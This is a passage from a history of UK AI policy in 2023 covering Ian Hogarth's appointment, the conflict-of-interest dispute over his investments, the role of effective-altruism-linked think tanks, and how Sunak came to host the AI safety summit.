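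Hogarth was not optimistic that governments would listen. He expected the race to continue and thought it would probably take a catastrophe, such as a major misuse of AI, to wake them up. Two months later he was working for the British government.

### How he came to be chosen

TIME called the essay "viral", and Al-Sibai and Longreads recommended or summarized it for general readers. Nobody has produced evidence that Sunak read it, but the people who chose Hogarth in June almost certainly knew of it. The essay had no visible effect on ministers at first. Within days, Jeremy Hunt was saying that Britain had to win the race, and the press release of 24 April was about sovereign capability.

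How Hogarth got the job is also unclear. He told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he found the request daunting because he would have to do the work on top of his day job, but he did not say who had asked him. Matt Clifford is a plausible guess. He designed the taskforce, invested in technology companies in the same city as Hogarth, and became vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board, but neither man has publicly said that Clifford suggested Hogarth.

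The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* gives two starting dates for Hogarth, 12 June in a table and 14 June in the text below it, both earlier than the public announcement on 18 June. On 12 June Sunak also gave his speech at London Tech Week, in which he presented the taskforce's £100 million as safety funding. He had therefore probably decided on the taskforce's new purpose and its new chair together. Somebody must have approached Hogarth in early June or before, around the time Sunak was planning his summit.

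When ministers announced the appointment, they praised Hogarth's record as an entrepreneur, his annual report and his "strong commercial experience and connections", and mentioned his visiting professorship at University College London. The UK government did not mention the essay. Ministers who still defended a "pro-innovation" white paper had little reason to publicise that their new chair wanted to turn the AI companies into something like Cern. The closest the press release came to the essay was Hogarth's own statement that AI safety had been "under-resourced even as AI capabilities have accelerated". UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* (2023) connected the appointment with the extinction statement of 30 May instead.

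### Whether the essay changed minds in No 10

No participant has publicly credited the essay with persuading Sunak. The two people who described the 24 May meeting to TIME said he was worried by a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Sunak credits the company chiefs. Either account may be wrong on the details, but Hogarth has no obvious role in either.

Sunak did not adopt Hogarth's proposals. Ministers held no hearings under oath and did not try to merge any companies or ask them to slow down. The taskforce's testing of models came closest, since it would give the government some of the evidence Hogarth had wanted it to demand. But the companies agreed to the testing voluntarily, and Clifford and others were also arguing for it.

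The essay more likely made Hogarth the natural choice once Sunak wanted a safety body. The taskforce needed a chair whom AI researchers would take seriously, who could work quickly and who was not employed by the labs it would test. Many investors knew the industry as well as Hogarth did, and many academics had warned about extinction, but few people fitted both descriptions. He had also written that he would no longer fund the race, so he would have been an odd choice to lead an effort to build a British rival to GPT-4. His appointment is therefore good evidence that safety had become the priority in No 10 by mid-June.

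Hogarth might have got the job without the essay, since the annual report had already made him well known. In that case, the essay mattered mainly as a public statement of his views.

### The turn to safety research

Hogarth told peers he was instructed to report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and to quickly build a research team that could help the government work out "the appropriate guardrails". So safety was part of his job from the start, whereas the plan in April had been to build up Britain's own capability and buy AI for public services.

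Accounts of the taskforce soon blurred its original purpose with its later one. Carter, in *Chair of UK Gov's Foundation Model Taskforce Announced*, wrote that the government had funded it to build sovereign capabilities as well as to guide safety research. After the summit, Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* stated that it had been created in April to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced models, but it only took on that purpose in June.

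Nitarshan Rajkumar, a machine learning researcher, may have influenced the government's approach to AI safety before Hogarth arrived. He paused his doctorate in April to advise Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, who had recruited him. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described him in its first progress report as the only frontier AI researcher in a department of about 1,500 civil servants when Hogarth took over. Hogarth wrote there that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts to invest in AI safety. This testimony is useful because Hogarth was crediting someone else, but he did not say which decisions Rajkumar had influenced or whether any of his advice reached Sunak.

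Sunak backed the taskforce with people as well as money, letting Ollie Ilott, who ran the domestic side of his private office, leave to become its director. By September Hogarth had hired ten researchers, and he told peers that most of the spending so far had gone on recruitment. He was competing with companies offering ten times the salary. The advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, the head of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser.

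On 7 September the government renamed Hogarth's taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its stated mission was now to evaluate risk at the frontier of AI. Hogarth concentrated on threats much nearer than God-like AI. He told TIME that better coding tools would also help people to mount cyber attacks, and that AI might make it easier to design dangerous germs. This focus was partly consistent with his essay, in which he had expected a catastrophe to come from misuse. The threats were also familiar to security officials, who had spent their careers defending the country against such attacks.

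The claims about access were less well supported. The Frontier AI Taskforce reported that the companies had committed to "deep model access", a stronger phrase than the "early or priority access" Sunak had announced. When TIME asked Hogarth what kind of access the government had secured, he declined to share details.

Peers questioned whether the taskforce had become too narrow. Baroness Harding observed that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and doubted that AI researchers alone could build guardrails. Hogarth pointed to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor on the board, and to the security experts. He denied giving up on AI's benefits and described the issue as "a sequencing challenge", with national security first and public services later. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had written to ministers in June, supported having a taskforce but wondered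 why such security work was not in the Ministry of Defence. On 2 November Sunak made the taskforce, by then defined by its safety work, permanent as the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair.

### The dispute over his investments

Hogarth was an investor in some of the companies the taskforce would deal with, including Anthropic, one of the three labs that had promised Britain access to their models. He had disclosed his Anthropic investment in his essay. When the government announced his appointment, it said he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, but it did not name the companies.

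Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, raised the matter at the September hearing and suggested publishing the steps taken, to protect Hogarth as much as anyone else. He welcomed the idea and said that he and Sarah Munby, the technology department's most senior civil servant, had gone through every investment he had made. He said selling had been "reasonably expensive" and that there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares to take an unpaid job.

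Stowell wrote to the department ten days later. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement of the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and she would not publish it. She offered to meet instead. She also wrote that they "are putting in place" the measures, although Hogarth had started four months earlier. Private shares take time to sell, and a public list might have hurt the price. Keeping the names secret is harder to justify, at least for Anthropic, which Hogarth had already named in the Financial Times.

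The government did eventually name them. In a register last updated in February 2025, the UK government identified four companies within the taskforce's scope:

- Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, whose shares Hogarth had sold;
- Stability AI, the British maker of an image generator, from which he had arranged to receive no personal gain.

He had also sold his stake in Faculty, which officials had not considered a conflict. The sale prices were based on the companies' value in June 2023, not at the time of sale, so Hogarth could not profit from anything that happened after he took office. He agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share private information he learned as chair.

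Hogarth's connection to Stability AI is awkward because its head of public policy, Ben Brooks, sat beside him at the Lords hearing, welcomed his appointment and asked the government to put more money into the kind of open models the company made. Nothing in the transcript suggests that Hogarth favoured the company, but without a published list the peers could not easily have known of the connection.

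Hogarth also remained a partner at Plural, but he had to withdraw from its decisions about companies within the taskforce's scope. That rule is sensible, but outsiders cannot check whether it is followed. In October 2023 Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* investigated possible conflicts of interest among the people around the taskforce. It mainly criticised Clifford and the researchers, and it quoted the government's assurance about Hogarth. Byline Times asked whether the same duties applied to everyone else, but the department did not reply.

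Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic shares now looks like a large sacrifice. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion.

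## Think tanks and the effective altruism network

Byline Times reported that some of the taskforce's members belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and that the movement's money was widespread in research on extreme AI risks. Parts of the movement prioritise existential risk, often because of long-termism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. British research groups with ties to these ideas had been asking ministers to prepare for catastrophes well before ChatGPT.

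### The groups and their funders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, began in 2018 as a team inside Bostrom's institute and became independent in 2021.

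The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), first called Alpenglow, tried most directly to influence ministers and officials. Its two founders knew Whitehall better than most of the academics who worried about extinction. Angus Mercer had been a policy adviser and speechwriter in the international development secretary's office, according to CSER's *Angus Mercer*. Sophie Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently the Cabinet Office, and had helped start a grassroots organisation inside government, according to CSER's *Sophie Dannreuther*.

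CLTR's money came largely from donors who shared its concerns. By June 2022 it had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Tallinn, and $100,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, has also supported CLTR. Its *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* lists a recommended grant of $769,000.

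Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that mostly gives away Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's fortune, recommended £4 million for CLTR over three years and offered to match up to £3 million from other donors. The EA Forum's list of funders up to June 2022 does not include this grant, so it probably came later and may not have paid for any of CLTR's work in spring 2023. Open Philanthropy also funded GovAI and Bostrom's institute. A few rich people worried about AI therefore supported most of these groups, and anyone can trace this network in the groups' own records.

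### What they asked for before ChatGPT

In June 2021, while the government was still dealing with COVID-19, CLTR published *Future Proof*, a plan for preparing Britain for "extreme risks". *Future Proof* argued that ministers should act soon, because the public's willingness to prevent the next disaster would fade (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021). Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher at Bostrom's institute, had already advised the prime minister's office and the Cabinet Office. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, a figure that rests on his own judgement because there are no past human extinctions to count.

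The plan was modest in cost and mostly concerned with how government works. On AI, Ord and his co-authors asked ministers to:

- track progress in AI research, for £600,000 a year;
- bring technical experts into government through a fellowship scheme, for £1.5 million a year;
- keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, and persuade other countries to do the same;
- stress-test the security of AI systems throughout their lives, for £200,000 a year;
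- update the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

They also wanted £35 million a year to give researchers free computing power, including for work on AI safety. Their largest proposal for reorganising government, at £8.3 million a year, included a chief risk officer. Ord had suggested a "three lines of defence" system, borrowed from business, to a parliamentary committee. Departments would manage their own risks, the chief risk officer would hold them to account, and an independent institute would check the work of both.

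Politicians of several parties praised the plan, including Oliver Letwin, a former Conservative minister, and Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary. Penny Mordaunt, then a minister in the Cabinet Office, said that the government needed to "follow and understand" the work of Bostrom's institute. Ord, Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER recalled her remark in CSER's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, where they urged Britain to improve its own resilience and then lead other countries, starting with yearly meetings of national risk officers.

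The idea of Britain as world leader on extreme risk was therefore available in Whitehall before Sunak took it up. But the three men were thinking of pandemics as much as AI, and they wanted officials to meet and compare risk assessments, whereas Sunak wanted political leaders to meet the heads of AI companies.

### The passage in the 2021 AI strategy

The groups' clearest early success came in September 2021, when Boris Johnson's government wrote near the end of its *National AI Strategy* that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals differ from those of its makers. The next paragraph covered dangers "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure.

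Ministers then promised that the Office for AI, a small unit that coordinated AI policy, would organise work across government to assess long-term risks, including a review of the government's technical expertise. They also promised that officials would work with the security services, the armed forces and "leading researchers" on how to prevent catastrophic risks. They added that government needed a "more precise and timely approach" to monitoring progress in AI.

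There is good reason to think CLTR influenced this text. Three months earlier, *Future Proof*, which Ord co-wrote, had asked for extreme risks to be included in the "upcoming AI strategy", and two of its requests, for tracking progress and for more technical expertise, closely match parts of the text. Supporters in the effective altruism movement have credited *Future Proof* with the passage. But the government credited its AI Council, a committee of outside experts, with a "key role" in the strategy as a whole, and officials who had read Bostrom's work could have written a similar passage without CLTR's help.

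The critic Andrew Orlowski has made the opposite complaint, that the passage was tiny. In *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023), he counted three paragraphs in a 62-page document and took this to mean that ministers had sensibly concluded that AI "just wasn't very likely to harm us". He is right about the length, but the ministers gave no estimate of the likelihood of harm and wrote that they took the risk seriously.

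The passage had little effect on policy over the next year. Ritchie and colleagues quote the policy paper of July 2022, in which ministers asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", nearly the reverse of planning for a machine nobody has yet built. The passage probably mattered mainly because it made the subject respectable inside government. In April 2023 Sunak's spokesman told journalists that the government was "well aware" of the risks of artificial general intelligence, a position already eighteen months old.

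### From January to June 2023

Early in 2023 an expert panel published the government's Future of Compute Review, about the computing power ("compute") that British researchers would need. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023), five specialists from CLTR, CSER, GovAI and OpenAI welcomed the review's plan for a national AI computing facility. But they called the review a "missed opportunity" because it devoted only one short paragraph to the dangers of compute-intensive AI and made no recommendations about them.

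They argued that computing power is an unusually good thing for governments to control, because a few suppliers provide it and officials can easily measure it. They made four suggestions. Researchers who wanted large amounts of public computing power should show they would use it responsibly. Companies should report their largest training runs to the government, and might later need a licence for them. Cloud providers should check who their biggest AI customers were, as banks do. Academics should get access to the leading companies' models, because training their own would be too expensive.

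The proposals covered only the few companies that trained the largest models, so a minister could have accepted them without burdening the rest of the industry. The groups were also close to the labs. Girish Sastry, who signed the reply, worked at OpenAI, and the signatories quoted Sam Altman's view that governments should have "insight" into very large training runs.

The white paper followed on 29 March, and the consultation question on reporting computing power resembled one of the groups' suggestions. CSER pointed out that ministers had cited two works that its past or present staff had worked on. One, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, also lists Dario Amodei as a contributor. The other, by Jess Whittlestone of CLTR and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was about how governments should monitor AI. The citations show that the groups' research reached officials in time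 for the white paper, which still called regulation of foundation models premature.

The Cambridge researchers also raised concerns besides extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh welcomed the white paper's mention of existential risk, but Harry Law worried that existing regulators lacked money and skills. Kerry McInerney warned about AI recruitment tools that did not do what their makers promised. She and two colleagues wanted officials to do more to police companies' exaggerated claims about AI.

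The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) formally replied to the white paper that summer, in a consultation that closed on 21 June. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023) mentions Britain's "commitment to global leadership in AI safety", so CLTR finished writing it after Sunak had changed course. CLTR recommended standards for everyone who makes or uses foundation models, preparations to regulate the most advanced ones, and a voluntary pilot in which the labs would share information about their models' capabilities and use of computing power. It wrote that it had expected parts of the white paper to date quickly, but that things had changed "even more quickly than we expected", which suggests that it had not secretly arranged the change.

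### What the meeting logs can show

The UK government logged five meetings about AI for Sunak between April and June, none of them with a think tank. Michelle Donelan's department, DSIT, logged a roundtable on AI that she held at the end of August with GovAI, CLTR and six other organisations, including the Trades Union Congress and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. By then the summit was two months away and the taskforce had its chair.

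The logs are a poor guide to less public contacts. Those for political advisers in No 10 cover only meetings with senior media figures. The UK government's *Number 10 special advisers meetings with senior media figures* (2023) lists three meetings that quarter for Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, all with journalists, so a meeting with Mercer would not have appeared there. Ministers' logs also have gaps. mySociety's *Opening up government ministers’ meetings with lobbyists* (2023) describes a request for records of Liz Truss's meetings as trade secretary, and officials replied that they held no information on some of them. It suggests that ministers sometimes leave out meetings they consider private or political.

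In June 2021, a week after *Future Proof* came out, Clifford interviewed Mercer, Dannreuther and the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis on his podcast and called the subject "both urgent and important". He therefore knew CLTR's case almost two years before he designed the taskforce. They talked mostly about biological threats, and Clifford also began with bioweapons on television in June 2023. The earlier conversation may have influenced him, but by 2023 anybody who talked to the labs would have heard about bioweapons, and Clifford traced his own alarm to a demonstration by Reid Hoffman.

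### Pressure from outside the movement

In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release and before any of the public warnings, the government's AI Council told ministers to work out quickly what foundation models meant for policy. It later welcomed the taskforce as a response. The council wanted Britain to lead in an important technology and wanted to improve wider well-being. Neil Lawrence, who protested to ministers in June about talk of existential threats, was a member, so effective altruism is unlikely to explain the council's advice. The council last met on 21 June, according to *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024* (Seger, 2024), a briefing that GovAI and the think tank Demos used for a discussion of British policy.

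The Tony Blair Institute, a large organisation that advises governments, had a different plan. In February 2023 Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague called for "sovereign" general-purpose AI systems and the supercomputers to run them. Ministers announced a supercomputer in March and a taskforce for sovereign capability in April. In mid-June the two men proposed a national laboratory, called Sentinel, to research and test safe AI. They also wanted the taskforce to report directly to the prime minister and the AI Council to close. All three happened in some form, but the proposals came just after Sunak's speech at London Tech Week, too late to inspire the summit or the agreement on access to models. Blair and Hague may have heard what was coming or reached the same conclusions as No 10.

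Onward, a Conservative-leaning think tank, had the best personal connection to Sunak, whose deputy chief of staff, Will Tanner, used to run it. The record of its contacts on AI is thin, though. Tom Skinner, an adviser in the science department, went to an Onward evening reception on 3 May, according to DSIT's *special advisers' hospitality, April to June 2023*. His attendance doesn't show that Onward wrote the government's AI policy, and critics of effective altruism should apply the same standard to their own evidence.

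Some proposals from inside and outside the movement can be set beside what the government did.

| Proposal | Who made it | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Track AI progress and hire technical experts | Ord and colleagues, June 2021 | Promised work on both in September 2021, and hired researchers for the taskforce in 2023 |
| A chief risk officer | Ord and colleagues, June 2021 | Announced nothing of the kind in spring 2023 |
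| Reports on very large training runs | Whittlestone and colleagues, early 2023 | Asked for views in the white paper, then left it out of the June announcements |
| Academic access to the labs' models | Whittlestone and colleagues, early 2023 | Obtained a voluntary promise of access for research and safety in June |
| Sovereign AI systems and supercomputers | Tony Blair Institute, February 2023 | Funded a supercomputer in March and the taskforce in April |
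| A national laboratory to test AI | Tony Blair Institute, mid-June 2023 | Set up the AI Safety Institute in November |

The groups around effective altruism were most successful when they asked for expertise and access to models. They failed to win compulsory duties on companies, which mattered most to those who wanted to slow or control the AI race. The Blair Institute's February proposals fit the spring's growth policy fairly well, and its June proposals fit the safety policy that replaced it.

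### The charge that effective altruists captured the policy

Politico made the charge in a 2023 article, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, which Byline Times pointed its readers to. The Byline Times article reports an investigation by The Citizens, a non-profit group of journalists who work on data and democracy, so the article and the investigation should count as one source. The Citizens wrote that the "combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" explained why the summit's agenda included far-off dangers but not immediate harms.

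They examined four people connected with the taskforce.

- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. He was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky later advised Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which worked with the British government before the summit. Christiano also sat on the board of Ought, which received $5 million from a fund of Sam Bankman-Fried's failed cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.
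- David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to the movement. The largest sum was $1 million from Open Philanthropy, and $880,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He had also mentored people for 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers service.
- Yoshua Bengio ran Mila, to which Google had given $10 million since 2016. He had co-founded a company, Element AI, whose buyer did business with British public bodies.
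- Matt Clifford's company had investors from DeepMind.

The case is much stronger for the first two than for the others. The Citizens offered no evidence that Clifford belonged to the movement, and their complaint about Bengio concerns Google, apart from a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant that Krueger helped Mila get. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" his grant money, but such grants normally pay for a researcher's staff and equipment, and neither publication showed that he kept any of it. It was fair to ask whether Christiano still had a stake in OpenAI, and the department did not answer.

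The timing is a bigger problem for the charge. The Citizens examined the taskforce as it stood in October 2023, but Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, before Ian Hogarth started building his team. The researchers Hogarth recruited over the summer could have shaped the summit's programme, as The Citizens suspected, but they could not have persuaded Sunak to hold it. Showing that the network persuaded him would require evidence of contact in the spring.

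Other critics went further with less evidence. Orlowski wrote in the online magazine Spiked that "the weirdos have captured Westminster", and blamed fringe ideologies and the billionaires who funded them. He cited Katherine Fletcher, a Conservative MP who asked technology companies in March 2023 how anyone could stop a clever program that wanted to survive, but he did not connect her with the movement. If an ordinary backbencher was already asking the question, it is easier to believe that the idea was circulating widely.

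Two years later in America, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of using "propaganda money" to buy a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. According to Fortune (2025), his evidence included a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways, including censorship, that the gap is almost no evidence of what the grants did. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and wanted the benefits too. Hogarth had made the word "Godlike" famous in Britain, and The Citizens traced no grant to him.

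### How far the replies succeed

The people The Citizens named had often met, and some had paid or employed one another. These links and their shared concern do not show that they coordinated, because people in a small research field tend to have such links anyway. In 2021 few organisations funded research on AI catastrophe, so most people who did it took money from the same few places. The connections still matter, because advisers who have read the same books and depend on the same donors are less likely to challenge each other.

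The worry had also spread far beyond the movement. Stephen Hawking had warned in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and Geoffrey Hinton came to worry after a career in the field. According to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were "in a state of panic" about the extinction statement by June. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter in Parliament when he argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the white paper "toothless exhortation", but he was talking about regulation in general.

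One weakness in this reply is that the movement's money helped to spread the worry. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. It had also supported OpenAI early on, with $30 million in 2017, and several of Anthropic's first backers, including Tallinn, were close to the movement. Sunak may therefore have heard some of its ideas from the company chiefs without ever meeting a campaigner. That is the most persuasive version of the charge, but the funding becomes a weaker explanation over time. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was small beside the $10 billion that Microsoft put in, by Seger's figure, in 2023. Hinton and Bengio also signed the extinction statement, which gave it weight regardless of who funded its publication.

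Funding for a think tank's reports is not evidence that ministers read them or followed their advice. If the network had captured the policy, one would expect the June announcements to include its main demand, compulsory oversight of the biggest training runs, but they did not. Critics could answer that the movement really wanted research money and a summit, but its British groups had asked in writing for more than that.

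AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a more careful criticism. The group, which campaigns on the harms of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to treating general AI as the only subject. It argues that long-termism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. This could be true even if these movements did not capture government policy. Well-funded groups could afford full-time specialists who had proposals ready when ministers wanted them, while poorer groups working on discrimination or workers' rights often could not.

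### Persuading Sunak or supplying the policy

The groups had probably made it easier for officials to take the subject seriously, through the 2021 strategy and the research that ministers cited in the white paper. The evidence that they persuaded Sunak is weak. He credits the company chiefs, and one of them, Demis Hassabis, gave him the private briefing on existential threats that the New Statesman (2026) reported. Ritchie and colleagues work at GovAI and would have had reason to mention any part it played, but they claim no credit for GovAI or CLTR. A private conversation between CLTR and one of Sunak's advisers that spring would change this judgement, and such a conversation cannot be ruled out from the logs.

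Once Sunak had made up his mind, these groups had much to offer him. In August 2023 CLTR and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, published a joint briefing on AI risk (Janjeva and Mulani 2023). The Turing Institute's defence and security programme supported the research. By then, AI risk concerned the security establishment as much as philosophers. The Citizens reported that researchers from the effective altruism movement also joined the taskforce. The government needed them because few other people knew how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

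Organisations gain influence by supplying staff to government, and other think tanks have done this since. The best-documented secondments are from the Tony Blair Institute. It hired the civil servant who led the government's AI programme and then lent them back to their old job, according to *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, a news report reprinted by the anti-nuclear group Salisbury CND. Another of the institute's staff spent eleven months in the science department and said he had played a key role in drafting Labour's plan for AI.

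The 2021 CLTR plan, by Ord and colleagues, had asked for such a route into government for technical experts. Jade Leung, who contributed to the plan as an AI governance researcher, took that route after working at OpenAI. By May 2026 she was chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and an adviser to Keir Starmer, according to The Star.

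## Why Sunak was receptive: his background, Britain's place abroad and political advantage

Other leaders heard much the same warnings as Rishi Sunak, but he was the one who called a world summit. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had been to the White House three weeks before they came to Downing Street, and anybody could read the pause letter or the extinction statement. Sunak's career had taught him to take technology founders seriously, and Britain wanted a field in which it could lead. His critics say he was also looking for his next job.

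### An investor's view of technology

Sunak took a business degree at Stanford University, in Silicon Valley. A Stanford contemporary told the Guardian that Sunak thought of himself as a "tech bro", according to Punching Up's *The AI white paper explained* (2023), from a University of Sheffield journalism site. He worked in finance for 14 years before entering politics, partly investing in technology companies. He told Tools and Weapons that working in California had made him think about AI before he became prime minister, and that he wanted Britain to be well placed for it.

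This background explains why he gave the heads of AI companies his time and believed what they told him, but not why he became worried, since many technology investors thought the fears absurd. On 8 June 2023, the day after he announced his safety summit, Sunak stood beside Joe Biden and praised an essay that one of America's leading venture capitalists had just published. He almost certainly meant Marc Andreessen, who had argued that week that AI would save the world and that people were wrong to fear it would kill them. Sunak cited the essay for its account of the benefits, then said AI also posed "very real risks".

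He could hold both views because he thought safety was good for growth. In 2026 he argued that voters who believed companies were developing AI recklessly would turn against it, and that a serious accident would push governments into clumsy regulation. A prime minister could reason this way without thinking extinction likely, as long as he thought that an accident was possible and that the public would blame the technology. Sunak's spokesman had made a similar point in May 2023, saying the government's starting point was "safety and reassuring the public".

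Being prime minister probably mattered too. Sunak said in a 2026 interview that he had not fully appreciated the scale of hostile cyber activity against Britain until he took office and began to spend more time on national security. If so, the warning that AI would help attackers added to a danger he was already reading about. He may have been projecting a later concern backwards, since the interview was largely about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws. But his taskforce's early work concentrated on cyber attacks and biological weapons, which fits his recollection.

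### Britain outside the European Union

Since the vote to leave the EU, British ministers had wanted Britain to lead the world on AI rules. Ritchie and colleagues quote Theresa May's promise at Davos in 2018 to make Britain "the place to come" for AI. In 2021 Oliver Dowden, then technology secretary, wrote that leaving the EU gave the country a chance to set the global path for digital regulation.

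Britain had limited means of doing so. Ritchie and colleagues point out that it lacks America's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to set rules for a huge market, and China's economic weight. No leading AI developer was British-owned. DeepMind had started in London in 2010, but Google bought it in 2014, and OpenAI and Anthropic were American. When the UK government announced the summit, it pointed to DeepMind's headquarters at King's Cross, the London offices that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened, and a promise by the American software company Palantir to base its European AI development in Britain. The government also ranked Britain third in AI, behind the United States and China, and said that leaving the EU let it act "more quickly and agilely".

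A country in this position can still host a meeting, and might even be a more acceptable host than one with a national champion to protect, although nobody in the government seems to have made that argument in public. Hosting also suited a government that did not want to pass laws, because it could show leadership without imposing anything on the companies it hoped to attract.

Meanwhile, the United States and the EU dealt with technology through their Trade and Technology Council, which Britain could not join after leaving the EU, as the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* explained. American and European officials met in Sweden in late May 2023 to discuss AI rules without Britain, according to Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK*.

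The Conservatives had gone into the 2019 election hoping for a full free trade deal with America, but by June 2023 Sunak had given up on getting one soon, according to an AFP report in the Manila Bulletin, *UK PM in US to discuss tech, Ukraine with Biden*. He needed something else to bring to Washington, and AI was being widely discussed.

### From Hiroshima to Washington

Sunak was already discussing AI with other leaders before he reached Japan. Bloomberg's *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023) reported that he had raised AI regulation that week at a summit of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that Britain stayed in after leaving the EU.

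Sunak then made his remarks about guardrails on 18 May, on his way to the G7 summit (The National, *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe*, 2023), so he cannot have been reacting to what the other leaders told him there. On the same day BT, the telecoms company, announced that it would cut up to 55,000 jobs by the end of the decade, partly by using AI, and LBC reported Sunak's comments in that context. His spokesman called AI "a problem that can't be solved by any one country acting unilaterally". Downing Street was therefore talking about international action six days before the company chiefs arrived, although nobody had mentioned an AI summit.

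The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. Their communiqué, G7 (2023), covered AI in part of one long paragraph that also covered virtual worlds and quantum computing. They told their ministers to set up a working group, the Hiroshima AI process, to discuss generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) by the end of the year. They suggested that it consider governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, and accepted that each country might regulate in its own way. The paragraph does not mention extinction or loss of control.

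Sunak later said that he and Biden had a good conversation about AI during one of the G7 sessions in Hiroshima and agreed to discuss guardrails with other countries. The UK government's June announcement described the G7 members as united in wanting a shared approach. Neither account suggests that anyone in Hiroshima frightened him about AI. The meeting gave him evidence that other leaders would discuss it, which would be useful to a prime minister considering inviting them to a summit.

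The G7 may also have influenced the summit's subject. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said in October 2023 that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7, according to ITPro Today. The G7's Hiroshima list already included copyright, transparency and disinformation, but not extreme risks. White was defending the summit days before it opened, so he had reason to make the choice sound well planned. If he was right, Sunak picked the topic partly because no other forum had taken it up, though he could still have been sincerely worried about it.

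Sunak landed in Washington late on 6 June. LBC's *My time on the plane to the US with Rishi Sunak* (2023) explains that he wanted to extend Britain's military partnership with America to economic security, and wanted the two countries and their allies to be ahead of China in AI. The reporter also noticed "a hint of Britain's diminished role" in the small welcoming party, which included about six soldiers.

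The government announced the summit on 7 June, the day before the two leaders held their talks. Biden therefore publicly backed a plan that Britain had already announced, though officials had presumably cleared it with the White House first. At their joint appearance, recorded in full in Biden's *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak* (2023), Sunak called the two countries the world's foremost democratic AI powers and said that they had agreed to work together on AI safety. He also used AI to defend Brexit, telling Americans who wondered what kind of partner Britain would now be that it was free to regulate new technologies more quickly and flexibly.

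The BBC's Chris Mason asked whether the Atlantic Declaration, the economic agreement Biden and Sunak had signed, was an admission that Sunak had failed to get a trade deal. Biden answered by talking about minerals and then AI. He said that the people who built AI were worried about it "getting out of hand", and that America was looking to Great Britain "to lead that effort this fall". He also talked about machines that might begin to think for themselves, but the only specific measure he mentioned was watermarks to identify AI output.

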